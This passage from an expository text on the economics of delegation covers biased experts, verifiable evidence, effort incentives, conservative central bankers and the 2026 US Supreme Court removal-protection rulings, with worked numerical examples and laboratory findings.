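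Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary, whom the expert then advises. Suppose the surgeon's b is 0.3, so that his advice to the patient would convey nothing. If her family doctor has a bias of 0.15, the surgeon and the family doctor are only 0.15 apart, and the surgeon can tell the family doctor which of two categories the case falls into. The patient's loss is 0.066 if the family doctor decides, compared with 0.083 if the patient decides alone and 0.090 if the surgeon decides. Letting the surgeon decide subject to a ceiling would reduce the loss to 0.054, so the intermediary is most useful to a patient who can't enforce a ceiling.

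Even a very limited form of commitment can help. Suppose again that b is 0.3, and that the patient goes to a hospital equipped for only two operations, 0.34 and 0.66. She keeps the right to choose between them. The surgeon now prefers the smaller one if the disease is below 0.2 and the larger one otherwise, and she does best to follow his advice in both cases. Her loss is 0.058. With all operations available, she could have learned nothing from his advice. Her only commitment is to give up the operations she would have used to correct for his bias.

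### Asking more than one expert

A second opinion changes the comparison far more than any of this. Suppose two surgeons both know the state and both have a bias of 0.1. The patient asks each of them separately and acts on the lower number. If one surgeon tells the truth, the other can't gain by lying. Exaggerating has no effect because the patient ignores the higher number, and understating moves her decision further from what he wants. Both surgeons can therefore report the exact state, and the patient loses nothing, however large their shared bias is.

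The scheme is fragile, though. If the surgeons talk beforehand, they can agree to add 0.1 to both numbers. If they lean in opposite directions, taking the lower number favors the one who prefers small operations. And if each sees the state with some error, their honest numbers will often differ, and always taking the lower one will lead her to choose operations that are too small.

Another approach works when the decision has more than one dimension. The patient may have to decide both how much tissue to remove and whether to have chemotherapy afterwards. A surgeon may be biased on the first question but reliable on the second, and an oncologist may be the reverse. Battaglini showed in 2002 that a principal can sometimes learn everything by relying on each expert only on the dimension where their interests agree. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap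 Talk*, tested this idea in laboratory games with two advisers and two questions, each with two possible answers. Listeners got more information from two advisers than from one. The amount depended partly on whether an adviser's interests matched the listener's on a given question and how many different messages the advisers could send.

Legislatures use competing experts too. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2016), Battaglini, Lai and colleagues had two committees with conflicting interests inform a legislature. Under one rule, the legislature could choose any policy, which amounts to asking for advice. Under the other, it could choose only between a committee's proposal and the status quo, which is closer to delegation. The committees' information improved the legislature's decisions despite the conflict.

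### If the expert can prove what he says

So far the surgeon has had no way to prove what he says. Suppose instead that he has a scan that proves where the disease is. He can withhold the scan but can't forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) traces the study of disclosure that can be checked to work that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981.

The surgeon can now no longer hide the disease by staying silent. If he shows nothing, the patient will choose an operation that suits the average of the cases in which he would stay silent. He wants a larger operation than she would choose, so if the disease is worse than that average, he does better by showing her the scan. He therefore shows it in the worst cases, which lowers the average of the cases that remain and gives him the same reason to show the scan in the worst of those. This continues until he stays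 silent only when there is no disease. The patient always learns the state and loses nothing, whatever b is. At b = 0.5, her expected loss would have been 0.083 even under the best ceiling.

This removes the case for giving up control, as long as she knows that he has the evidence. If he might have none, she can't tell whether he is withholding it when he shows her nothing. The damage can be small, though. Suppose b is 0.1 and there is a 50% chance that he has a scan. He then withholds it when the disease is between 0.28 and 0.48, and she chooses 0.48 whenever he shows her nothing. Her average loss is 0.043, of which 0.042 is unavoidable because half the time nobody knows what the disease is. If she gave him full freedom, her average loss would be 0.052.

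She also has to be able to read the scan, or find someone else who can. If only the surgeon understands it, she still has to take his word for what it shows.

An expert can distort much real evidence, but he suffers some penalty for doing so. Kartik's model covers this case, which lies between a scan he can't forge and talk he can distort freely. The harder it is for the expert to lie, the more information he can convey, which may make listening to him more attractive relative to delegating.

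### What people do in the laboratory

*Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) tested this choice in two games. An uninformed principal could either hand the whole decision to an informed agent or keep it and listen to the agent's cheap talk. In one game, delegating was worse for the principal than keeping the decision, even if the agent's messages were worthless. In the other, theory predicted that the messages would convey nothing, and delegating was better for the principal than deciding without the agent's information.

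In the first game, principals almost always kept the decision and agents told the truth. In the second, significantly more principals delegated the decision than kept it, as the theory predicts. But the share who kept it was not negligible, and some of their agents gave them useful information although they had no strategic reason to.

Lai and Lim explain this with a level-k model, in which people reason only a limited number of steps about each other's strategies. A principal who expects the agent not to be fully strategic expects to learn something from the agent's advice. That expectation was correct in this experiment, so reluctance to delegate need not be a mistake. Other experiments find that people value control for its own sake, which could add to the reluctance.

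Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran their four-state game with 466 people in Amsterdam and let managers restrict the list of projects when delegating. The chance that interests were aligned was 75%, 60% or 40%. Participants first practised delegation and communication separately, for 20 rounds each, with a new random partner every round. The table shows the managers' choices in the last ten rounds of the delegation part.

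| Chance that interests align | Projects a manager should permit | Permitted three | Permitted two | Permitted one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 3 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 60% | 2 | 14% | 64% | 23% |
| 40% | 1 | 13% | 45% | 42% |

Managers gave less discretion as interests diverged, as the ally principle recommends, but in the 40% condition more than half of them still gave more than they should have. The experiment ran in two waves with slightly different rules, and only the 60% condition appeared in both, so the comparison between the 75% and 40% conditions is less reliable than it looks in the table.

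When managers could choose between delegating and listening to advice, they often kept the decision. They did not delegate significantly more or less often as interests came closer together. The theory had not predicted a trend, because a manager who can restrict the list has no consistent reason to prefer either arrangement. Workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted it when interests conflicted. Their messages were more informative than the simpler equilibria predict, especially when alignment was low.

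This need not mean that most of the workers were honest by nature. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of managers who believe what they are told may be enough to explain it. If some managers will act on a plain statement, even a calculating worker gains by keeping such statements meaningful for cases where he and the manager agree. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports an experiment designed to separate a preference for honesty from calculation. In the strategic part, the vast majority of truthful messages were the sender's best response to his beliefs about the other player.

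## Using discretion to pay for an expert's effort

So far, the surgeon has known the extent of the disease without any effort. Real surgeons have to order scans and study them, and a patient usually can't tell how carefully they did so. The patient can't offer a bonus, but she can give the surgeon influence over the decision, and an expert who expects to have influence has more reason to find out which decision is right.

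### Why the right to overrule discourages effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A chief executive may have the right to choose a division's projects but still approve whatever the division proposes, because she knows too little to choose anything else.

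In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical until investigated, and some are so bad that neither party would pick one at random. Each decides how hard to investigate, which determines their chance of learning what every project is worth. If the boss learns this, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate learns it, he has real authority, because she approves his proposal knowing that his favourite still gives her part of the profit she would get from her own.

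Let E be the probability that the boss learns the projects' values. If she keeps the right to decide, the subordinate's work affects the outcome only when she has learned nothing. His benefit from a little more effort is therefore proportional to 1 − E, so he works less when she investigates more.

If the principal hands over the right to decide, the expert can always act on what he finds. His benefit from extra effort is then proportional to 1 − βE, where β is the share of his best possible benefit that he would get from her favourite project. He still has some reason to work less, because she may find a project that suits him fairly well. But β is at most 1, and she also investigates less once she has given up the decision, so he works harder than he would if she had kept it.

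When the right project isn't known in advance, closer supervision makes the subordinate's work less likely to affect the choice. This differs from cases like embezzlement, where everybody knows beforehand what misconduct looks like and closer supervision usually makes people behave better. A boss may even benefit from having too many subordinates to supervise closely. She approves more projects she would not have chosen, but also gets more well-researched proposals.

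A subordinate may also withhold information that would help the principal investigate, because he fears that she will overrule him. He will do this if he expects to gain more from real authority than from her favourite project. An agent with formal authority doesn't have this reason to withhold information, because the principal can't overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole also treat discretion as part of an agent's pay. Giving the agent a decision he cares about makes the job more attractive, so the principal can lower his wage or take back some other decision. If effort is not a concern, she should hand over the decisions that matter little to her and a great deal to him.

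### What people do with authority

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned this model into a laboratory game with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent faced 35 cards lying face down. One was worth 40 points to the principal, one was worth 40 to the agent, and 33 were worth nothing to either. Another card, worth 10 points to each, lay face up. The principal first decided whether to give the agent the right to choose a card. Both players then chose a probability of learning where all the cards were, at a cost that rose with the square of that probability. Whoever lacked the right to choose could only recommend a card.

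The four versions of the game differed in how much each player earned from the other's favourite card. The table shows what the theory predicts for players who care only about their expected points.

| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Agent's effort, principal keeps control | Agent's effort, agent has control | Principal's profit, keeping control | Principal's profit, delegating |
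| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 35 | 25% | 45% | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 25% | 55% | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| 35 | 35 | 35% | 45% | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 35 | 20 | 35% | 55% | 23.3 | 25.6 |

Delegating should increase the agent's effort in every version, but it benefits the principal only in the last two. In those two, principals delegated only about 40% of the time. Their guesses about how hard agents would work were reasonable, and if those guesses were right, delegating would have been profitable in a clear majority of cases, so pessimism about the agents doesn't explain the low rate of delegation.

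Fehr and colleagues think the principals disliked the prospect of an agent overruling them. An informed principal whose agent had just ignored her recommendation was less likely to delegate in the next round than a principal who had learned nothing, although both had earned the same from the card. Principals also delegated more often in a control version where they never learned anything, so the agent had nothing to overrule, even though delegation was less profitable there.

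Players with control searched harder than the theory predicts. Between 30% and 50% of those without control did not search at all, although a 5% chance of finding every card cost them only about 0.06 points. They were right to expect an informed player with control to ignore them, since principals who knew the cards took their own favourite every time and agents did so 97.3% of the time. But giving up completely was a mistake, because the player with control often learned nothing and then almost always followed a recommendation. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people avoid effort they might later regret.

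The participants were students playing for about 35 dollars each. In one of the two versions where delegation was profitable, the predicted gain was only 0.7 points. Still, authority affected effort more than the theory predicts, and the principals were reluctant to give it up.

### Discretion that has to be worth the work

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate works a little harder with each increase in his chance of control, and if he finds nothing, his boss may still have found something herself. The principal is worse off when nothing changes unless the agent does the work. Johnson and Urpelainen modelled this situation in the 2012 manuscript of *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, with a group of states as the principal and the staff of an existing organisation as the agent. The same logic applies to a firm's budget.

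Suppose a firm's owner thinks one division's budget system is too generous. The system follows the division's needs, but always allows 0.6 more spending than she would choose if she knew those needs. The manager wants the division to spend b more than she would choose. If b is below 0.6, both want cuts, but he wants smaller ones. Johnson and Urpelainen call such an agent conservative. A revisionist agent wants more change than the principal does.

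The owner can keep the old system, which gives her a loss of 0.36. She can design a new one alone, and her best choice is then to fix spending at 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.083. Or she can let the manager design it, subject to a ceiling c on spending. If he does the work, he learns the state and chooses any spending level up to c, but the work itself lowers his payoff by 0.05. If he shirks, the old system stays.

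(The manuscript prints the payoff from acting alone as −R³/4, where R is half the width of the range of states. Its own formula gives −R²/3, which matches the loss of 0.083 here. Its propositions on how discretion changes with divergence also contain reversed wording, which its text and proofs correct.)

If the manager shirks, his loss is (0.6 − b)². If he works, he gets his way until he reaches the ceiling, and his average loss is (1 + b − c)³/3 plus the effort cost. He therefore works only if

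(1 + b − c)³/3 + 0.05 ≤ (0.6 − b)².

A larger b makes the expert harder to persuade to work. The old system is then closer to what he wants, so he loses less by shirking. Any given ceiling also stops him from choosing what he wants in more states, so he gains less by working.

| Divergence b | Best ceiling if effort were free | Lowest ceiling at which he works | Ceiling granted | Owner's average loss |
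| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.057 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.069 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.02 | none | 0.083 |

Up to a divergence b of about 0.275, the manager is willing to work under the ceiling the owner would have chosen without having to motivate him, so she lowers it as b grows. Above that, he would shirk under her preferred ceiling, so she has to raise it. At b = 0.35, he would work only if the ceiling were 1.02. Her average loss would then be 0.096, and she does better to design the system herself.

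She doesn't benefit from offering slightly less discretion than he requires. If b is 0.30 and she sets a ceiling of 0.75, he does nothing, the old system stays, and she loses 0.36. She therefore either gives him all the discretion he needs or doesn't delegate. She stops delegating when b reaches about 0.34, and just before that point the ceiling is about 0.95. An observer who looked only at managers who received a mandate could easily conclude that owners reward disagreement.

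The owner's loss rises with b throughout, so she would much rather employ the manager with b = 0.25 than the one with b = 0.32, even though she gives the latter more discretion. The ally principle therefore fails for the amount of discretion but still holds for the choice of agent.

If b is above 0.6, the manager wants more spending than the old system allows, and no arrangement can make both him and the principal better off. Johnson and Urpelainen show that if b is below 0.6, the manager proposes the terms, and rejecting them would leave the status quo in place, he will ask for full discretion and the principal will accept.

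### When closer agents get more discretion again

With a low effort cost, Johnson and Urpelainen find that discretion falls as divergence grows, provided the status quo is bad enough. That condition matters in the budget example, where cutting the effort cost to zero moves the turning point only from 0.275 to about 0.31, because a manager with b = 0.32 would rather keep the old system than accept a ceiling of 0.68. If the old system overspent by 1.2 instead of 0.6, the manager would accept the owner's preferred ceiling at every divergence up to 0.5, even with an effort cost of 0.05.

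The ally principle also holds if the agent is a revisionist. Suppose the manager wants the division to spend 0.32 less than the owner does. The owner now needs a floor on spending instead of a ceiling, and she can set it where she likes because the manager dislikes the old system so much that he will work anyway. Her average loss is 0.059, compared with 0.069 with a conservative manager whose preferences are equally far from hers. The further the revisionist's preferences are from hers, the higher she sets the floor.

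Sanctions and rewards can replace discretion. With b = 0.30, a penalty of 0.032 for shirking is enough to make the manager work under her preferred ceiling of 0.70. Both can also gain from the prospect of working together again. In a repeated version of the model, she gives him full freedom and he agrees to use only part of it, because either can end the cooperation. At the same b, he might agree to overspend by 0.2. Her average loss would then fall from 0.057 to 0.040, and his, not counting his effort, from 0.040 to 0.010. The arrangement lasts only if both care enough about future decisions.

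A rival expert weakens the agent's position. If either of two managers could design the system at the same cost, the owner picks the one whose preferences are closer to hers. She could also use her own staff if they know enough, or copy a system that already works elsewhere, which reduces her uncertainty. But more experts don't help if she needs all of them, because the one whose preferences are closest to the status quo then determines how much discretion she must give. The agent may get even more discretion if several principals have to approve the arrangement and one of them likes the status quo more than the agent does.

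### Taking away the safe option

The manager has bargaining power because the old system stays if he does nothing. If the owner would instead design the new system herself when he shirks, she would fix spending at her best guess, 0.5, and his average loss from shirking would be b² + 1/12 instead of (0.6 − b)². With b = 0.30, this raises his loss from 0.090 to 0.173, so he works under her preferred ceiling of 0.70. A more biased manager dislikes her best guess more, and the ceiling again falls as b rises.

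Johnson and Urpelainen write that their main findings hold under this change. In the running model, a higher effort cost can still force the owner to give more discretion, but greater divergence no longer does. Their unusual result therefore depends on the assumption that the status quo stays in place if the agent does nothing. They defend this assumption by arguing that a failed attempt to work with the agent may leave things unchanged for a long time, as it did during the creation of UNAIDS.

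A safe option can also be one of the actions on the agent's list. Aghion and Tirole consider a project that harms the principal but that the agent already knows will benefit him. Delegating may then reduce his effort, because he can choose that project without investigating. They propose forbidding it in advance.

According to Ball and Gao, Szalay showed in 2005 that forbidding a safe option can help the principal even if the agent shares her goals. Suppose b is 0 and learning the state would take the surgeon effort equivalent to a loss of 0.10. If the patient allows any operation, he chooses 0.5 without investigating, because guessing gives him a loss of only 0.083, and she has the same loss. If she forbids every operation between 0.36 and 0.64, guessing would give him a loss of 0.103, because he would have to choose an operation that is probably too small or too large. Investigating would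 give him a loss of 0.102, including his effort, so he investigates, and her loss falls to 0.002.

More freedom would not have worked here. An agent who may choose his favourite guess gains at most 0.083 by learning the state, so he will never investigate if the effort lowers his payoff by more than that. His gain also depends on which actions the principal forbids. If the patient allows only operations between 0.4 and 0.6, the surgeon gains 0.041 by learning the state, since he can do little with what he finds. If she allows only 0 and 1, he gains 0.25, but she loses 0.083 even when he investigates, which is no better than deciding alone.

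With a biased agent, either device may work. Suppose the surgeon's bias, b, is 0.2 and the effort of learning the state lowers his payoff by 0.07. Under the usual ceiling of 0.80, the information would raise his payoff by only 0.062 before subtracting that effort, so he does not investigate. He always performs the operation he would choose without information, 0.7, and the patient's average loss is 0.123. She can raise the ceiling to 0.86, which rewards him for finding severe disease. Or she can keep 0.80 as an option but forbid everything between 0.60 and 0.80, which rules out 0.7. In both cases he investigates, and her average loss falls to 0.030.

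Ball and Gao study which actions a principal should permit when a biased agent's effort determines his chance of learning the state. If the agent's bias is small, the principal should set a ceiling and also forbid a range of actions around the one the agent would choose without information. Semenov's lists of permitted actions have the same shape, but their purpose is to move an uninformed agent closer to what the principal wants. In Ball and Gao's model, the gap also makes staying uninformed worse for the agent. They also find that a small bias can reduce the harm this punishment does to the principal, which is one reason to choose a biased agent.

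If the bias is large and stronger incentives soon stop producing much extra effort, a ceiling alone is best. The ceiling already excludes the action the agent would choose without information, so no gap is needed to exclude it. In the running model, where the ceiling is 1 − b, it excludes this action when b is above 0.25.

Ball and Gao also find that if information takes a lot of effort to acquire, the principal may want to add an option that both parties consider too high in every state. For the surgeon with b = 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.80, this might be an operation of 1.3, which he would choose only if the disease were above 0.85, because 0.80 would then be further from what he wants. The extra option raises his gain from learning the state from 0.062 to 0.073. It also raises the patient's loss when the surgeon investigates from 0.029 to 0.048, so it makes sense only if incentives that harm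 the patient less are not enough to make him investigate.

A gap works only if the agent has to choose something from the list. When the patient forbids the middle, the unbiased surgeon's total loss rises from 0.083 to 0.102, and he might refuse the case if he could. The manager can effectively refuse by leaving the old budget system in place. If the owner forbids some of the budgets he might choose, she makes working less attractive to him without making shirking any worse. She has to give him more discretion, pay him in some other way, or find a way to end the old system without him.

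### Why the agent overstates his costs

An agent who receives discretion in return for effort gains by exaggerating how hard the work is. The manager with b = 0.25 and a true cost of 0.05 gets a ceiling of 0.75. If he convinces the owner that the cost is 0.10, she raises the ceiling to 0.84. If he convinces her it is 0.12, she raises it to 1.05, more than she would ever want the division to spend. Her average loss rises from 0.042 to 0.055, but she still accepts because designing the system alone would give her a loss of 0.083.

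A manager whose preferences are further from hers can exaggerate his cost less. With b = 0.32, he can claim a cost of at most about 0.07 before she prefers to do without him. A manager may also gain by pretending to like the old system more than he does. If the manager with b = 0.25 convinces her that his b is 0.32, his ceiling rises from 0.75 to 0.88. When effort is free, by contrast, an agent wants the principal to think he agrees with her.

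If the principal uses a gap instead, the agent may understate his cost. The unbiased surgeon could claim that his cost of investigating is 0.08 when it is really 0.10. The patient would then see no need to forbid the middle, and the surgeon would choose 0.5 without investigating. If he moderately overstated his cost, she would only widen the gap, but an extreme overstatement might persuade her to stop asking for an investigation.

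Johnson and Urpelainen call the problem of exaggerated costs a second-order principal-agent problem. To judge whether the work is as hard as the agent claims, the principal would need some of the expertise she is trying to obtain from him.

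## Choosing an expert because it disagrees

A principal choosing between two equally capable experts should sometimes pick the one who disagrees with her, because he may keep a promise that she would be tempted to break, or he may look harder at the evidence. In the cases covered so far, she only tolerated disagreement, even when it earned the expert more discretion.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation too much

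Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. A government that has promised low inflation is therefore tempted to create slightly more once wages are fixed. Wage-setters know this and ask for higher wages from the start, so inflation rises but employment does not.

As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more, relative to unemployment, than society does.

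A simplified version of his model shows how this works. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that wage-setters expect, and y employment, measured in percentage points above its normal level. Then

y = π − πᵉ + ε,

where ε is a shock that averages zero. The banker sees the shock before he acts, but wage-setters cannot foresee it. Society's loss is (y − k)² + π². The number k is positive because society wants more employment than the labour market produces, for instance because taxes discourage work. The banker minimises (y − k)² + wπ² instead, so a banker with w = 1 agrees with society and one with a higher w is more conservative.

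The banker's best choice is π = (πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + w). Wage-setters expect the average of this, which makes πᵉ equal to k/w. The result is

π = k/w − ε/(1 + w) and y = wε/(1 + w).

Average employment is zero for every w, so higher average inflation does not raise it. A more conservative banker lowers average inflation, k/w, but also offsets less of each shock, so a larger share of it reaches employment. The table uses a k of 1 and a typical shock (one standard deviation) of 2 points. It leaves out k², the part of society's loss that no banker can change.

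| Banker's weight on inflation, w | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches employment | Society's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 3.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 66% | 2.47 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 75% | 2.61 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 86% | 3.05 |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 4.00 |

A banker who cares slightly more about inflation than society does is always better than one who shares its preferences, because he lowers average inflation noticeably while still responding to shocks almost exactly as society wants. The best banker cares about inflation almost twice as much as society does. With a banker at w = 6, little average inflation remains, but he offsets less than half of each shock, so society would do better with a banker who shared its preferences.

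If shocks were twice as large, the best w would fall to about 1.3. If there were no shocks, the most extreme banker would be best, and a fixed rule of zero inflation would do just as well. Society therefore wants a banker whose preferences are closer to its own when larger shocks increase its need for the banker's judgement.

Appointing the banker is also less effective than a binding promise would be. If society could commit to zero average inflation and still respond to shocks as it liked, its loss would be 2.00, so the best banker achieves only about half of the possible gain.

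### Agents and trustees

Giandomenico Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), which is about the European Union, distinguishes two reasons to delegate. A government may delegate for efficiency, to save time or use somebody's expertise, or for credibility, because others doubt that it will stick to its own policy. An agent who does whatever the government wants can't help with credibility, since anybody who doubts the government will doubt the agent too.

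Majone therefore compares the second kind of delegate to a trustee. In law, a trustee owns the property he manages for the beneficiaries, and the person who set up the trust cannot tell him what to do with it. The comparison fits poorly with the definition Hawkins and colleagues use, in which a principal must be able to take back her authority.

A principal who wants expertise should choose somebody whose preferences are close to hers, as the ally principle recommends, and keep the power to replace him. If she wants credibility, she should instead choose somebody who disagrees with her in the right direction and make him hard to remove. The difference is sharpest after an election. A new government has good reason to replace an expert adviser it inherits who holds the old government's views, but central bankers are protected to prevent a new government from replacing them in this way.

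### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik study an adviser who shares the principal's goals but has a different opinion about the facts. Suppose the patient's best guess is that the disease is at 0.4, while her surgeon's is 0.6. Each believes the variance around their own guess is 0.083. If they knew where the disease was, they would choose the same operation.

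The patient decides, and without new evidence she will choose 0.4. A surgeon who shares her opinion expects a loss of 0.083 from that choice. A surgeon who disagrees expects a loss of 0.083 + 0.2² = 0.123, because he thinks the best choice is 0.2 away from hers. Showing her the state would reduce either surgeon's loss to zero. If investigating takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.10, only the surgeon who disagrees will do it, and the patient benefits from what he finds even if she is convinced that he is wrong.

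Different goals don't have this effect. A surgeon who shares the principal's opinion but has a bias of 0.2 also expects a loss of 0.123 if she guesses, but he still loses 0.04 if she knows the state, because she then chooses her ideal operation and not his. So the evidence is worth 0.083 to him, exactly what it is worth to an unbiased surgeon.

The drawback is that an adviser who wants to persuade may hide findings that support the other side. When he reports nothing, the principal suspects that he is hiding something, as with the scan that the surgeon could withhold but not forge. She then moves further from his view, which gives him another reason to find evidence he can show her. Che and Kartik find that she can do best with an adviser who disagrees with her somewhat, even though she sees less of what he finds.

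This argument supports consulting such an expert but not giving him discretion. If the surgeon could decide for himself, he would choose 0.6 and expect a loss of only 0.083, so he would have no more reason to investigate than a surgeon who shared the patient's opinion.

Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, give a reason to choose an expert who disagrees that still applies when the expert makes the decision. In an example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. Everybody gets 1 if the chosen policy is right and 0 if it is wrong. The president is 80% sure that R is right. A minister who is equally sure would expect to gain only 0.2 by learning the answer, while one who thinks either policy is equally likely to be right would expect to gain 0.5. If learning takes effort worth 0.3, only the undecided minister investigates,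 and the president's chance of getting the right policy rises from 80% to 100%.

In their main model, the minister also chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and his effort is proportional to the expected reduction in his uncertainty. A minister who leans towards R then rarely misses a case for R but often misses a case for L. The table shows the results when effort is burdensome enough that every minister stops investigating once he is 90% sure of one policy.

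| Minister's initial confidence in R | Chooses correctly if R is right | Chooses correctly if L is right | President's expected success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 98% | 56% | 90% |
| 67% | 96% | 79% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 98% | 65% |

The president should appoint a minister who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. In this two-policy case, his odds should be the square root of hers. She thinks R is four times as likely as L, so he should think R is twice as likely as L. The benefit is modest, though, and an undecided minister is no better for her than one who fully agrees with her.

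Ilinov and colleagues find that the best choice of minister is the same whether he makes the decision or only recommends one, and that picking the right minister typically works better than restricting his options. The president has to know what each candidate believes, perhaps from his public reputation. Ilinov and colleagues also doubt that Che and Kartik's result would hold if the adviser could choose what to look for, because he might then gather different evidence rather than more evidence.

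### Officials who care about policy

Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), explain why a legislature may end up with officials who disagree with it even though it doesn't value disagreement. Expertise in a field of regulation takes effort to acquire and may be worth little outside government, so officials who don't care about policy have no reason to acquire it. Those who do care will acquire it if they expect enough discretion to use what they learn.

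Suppose in the running model that a slacker has no bias but cares only 0.3 times as much about the outcome as a zealot. Even with complete freedom, he would gain only 0.025 by learning the state, so he won't learn it if doing so takes effort worth 0.05. A zealot with a bias of 0.2 gains 0.062 under the usual ceiling of 0.80, so he will. The legislature loses 0.029 with the zealot and 0.083 with the slacker.

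A zealot who shared the legislature's goals would serve it even better, but people who care enough about a subject to master it usually have views on it. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can't have a bureaucracy that is both expert and politically neutral. Job security also matters, because an official who expects the next government to dismiss him has less reason to learn the job.

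### Whether the promise not to interfere holds

Rogoff's remedy works only if the government leaves the banker alone. Suppose the banker has a w of 1.9 and wage-setters expect inflation of 0.53. By overruling him after wages were fixed, the government could reduce society's loss by 0.11 in a year without a shock and by 1.47 in a slump with a shock of −4. The gain from overruling him also grows with disagreement. If his w were 5, it would be 0.32 even in a year without a shock. If wage-setters expect the government to overrule him every time, average inflation goes back to 1 and the appointment achieves nothing.

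Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that a government that can't keep a promise about inflation may not keep one about its central bank either, so appointing a banker who disagrees with it only moves the problem. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) offers a partial answer. The government can still overrule the banker but suffers a fixed loss if it does. The banker therefore follows his own judgement in ordinary years and gives way in extreme ones, just enough to avoid being overruled.

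Laws that restrict dismissal are one way to make it harder to remove an expert, and the United States has recently tested how well such laws last. In 1914, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and protects consumers. It gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, for political reasons, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that the dismissal was illegal. Congress later created many more agencies with similar protection.

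In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it for him.

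Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, argued that Congress had relied on the old ruling when it designed these agencies. The majority answered that Congress can't legitimately rely on a power the Constitution gives to someone else. It also pointed out that the Court had struck down only the removal protection in earlier cases and left the rest of the law in force. An agency can therefore keep its discretion after losing the independence that persuaded Congress to grant it. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much if it had known that the president would control these agencies.

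The case differs from Rogoff's problem in that the protection restrained the president, while Congress, which wrote it, could have repealed it at any time. Even so, Congress could not guarantee that the protection would last, because that depended on how judges read the Constitution.

The Supreme Court majority also doubted that protected officials are independent, arguing that those who are safe from the president often become more dependent on Congress. Gorsuch added that Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. His main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and perhaps his close ties to lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. A principal who protects an expert whose preferences differ from hers also protects his other aims, which may not be why she chose him.

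On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the protection against dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. By five votes to four, the Court let her stay in office while she challenges the dismissal, because he had not given her notice and a chance to respond. The majority's account of central banking closely resembles Majone's argument about credibility. In that account, Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and Congress realised that it had to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere. The majority also reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough for dismissal, governors would have this in mind when they voted.

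But the exception rests on the history of the first national banks, not on a general rule that agencies may be independent where credibility matters. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) lists agencies whose protection the dissenting justices now consider doubtful, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Federal Reserve's protection is also limited. The Court did not decide whether Trump may dismiss Cook for cause, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that presidents can still remove governors if they establish a legal cause more carefully.

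Congress could take back the powers it gave to the other agencies, but Gorsuch expects a president to veto such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other options. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. On most commissions the president's party holds only a bare majority, so at least one member of the other party would then have to agree. A president could still dismiss members who disagreed, but if that left too few commissioners, the agency could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements.

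## Discretion for international bureaucrats

A central banker answers to one government, but the staff of an international organisation, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or the World Bank, answer to many, and those governments often want different things. Hawkins and colleagues think states give some of these organisations far more freedom than others. They therefore think it is wrong to describe international organisations in general as runaway bureaucracies, as some protesters do, or as tools of powerful countries, as other critics do.

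### Why states delegate and how they keep control

States that face a common problem can act separately, cooperate directly or hand some authority to an international organisation. The organisation's staff can specialise in recurring work, such as tracking epidemics, so that each state doesn't have to train its own experts. They can also settle disputes, or draft a compromise when no government trusts another to do it. A government may also delegate to make its promises more credible, or to lock in a policy that its successors would otherwise reverse. Of these reasons, only specialisation is about relying on expertise, so wide discretion doesn't always mean that the staff know something states do not.

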